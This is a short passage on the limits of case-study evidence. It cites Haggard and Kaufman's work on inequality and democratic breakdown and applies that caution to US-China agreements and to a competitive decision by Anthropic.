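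Even a well-explained case may be unusual. Haggard and Kaufman tested a theory that the rich end democracy to avoid redistribution, using every change of regime in the world between 1980 and 2000. They found seven highly unequal countries where democracy had collapsed, and the theory's mechanism appeared in only two of them. Someone who had studied just one of those two would have thought the theory applied much more widely than it did. In both US-China cases here, the governments agreed to something, so these cases can't show how often such efforts fail. Anthropic's decision shows how one company responded to its competitors, and the Chinese or US government may reason differently.
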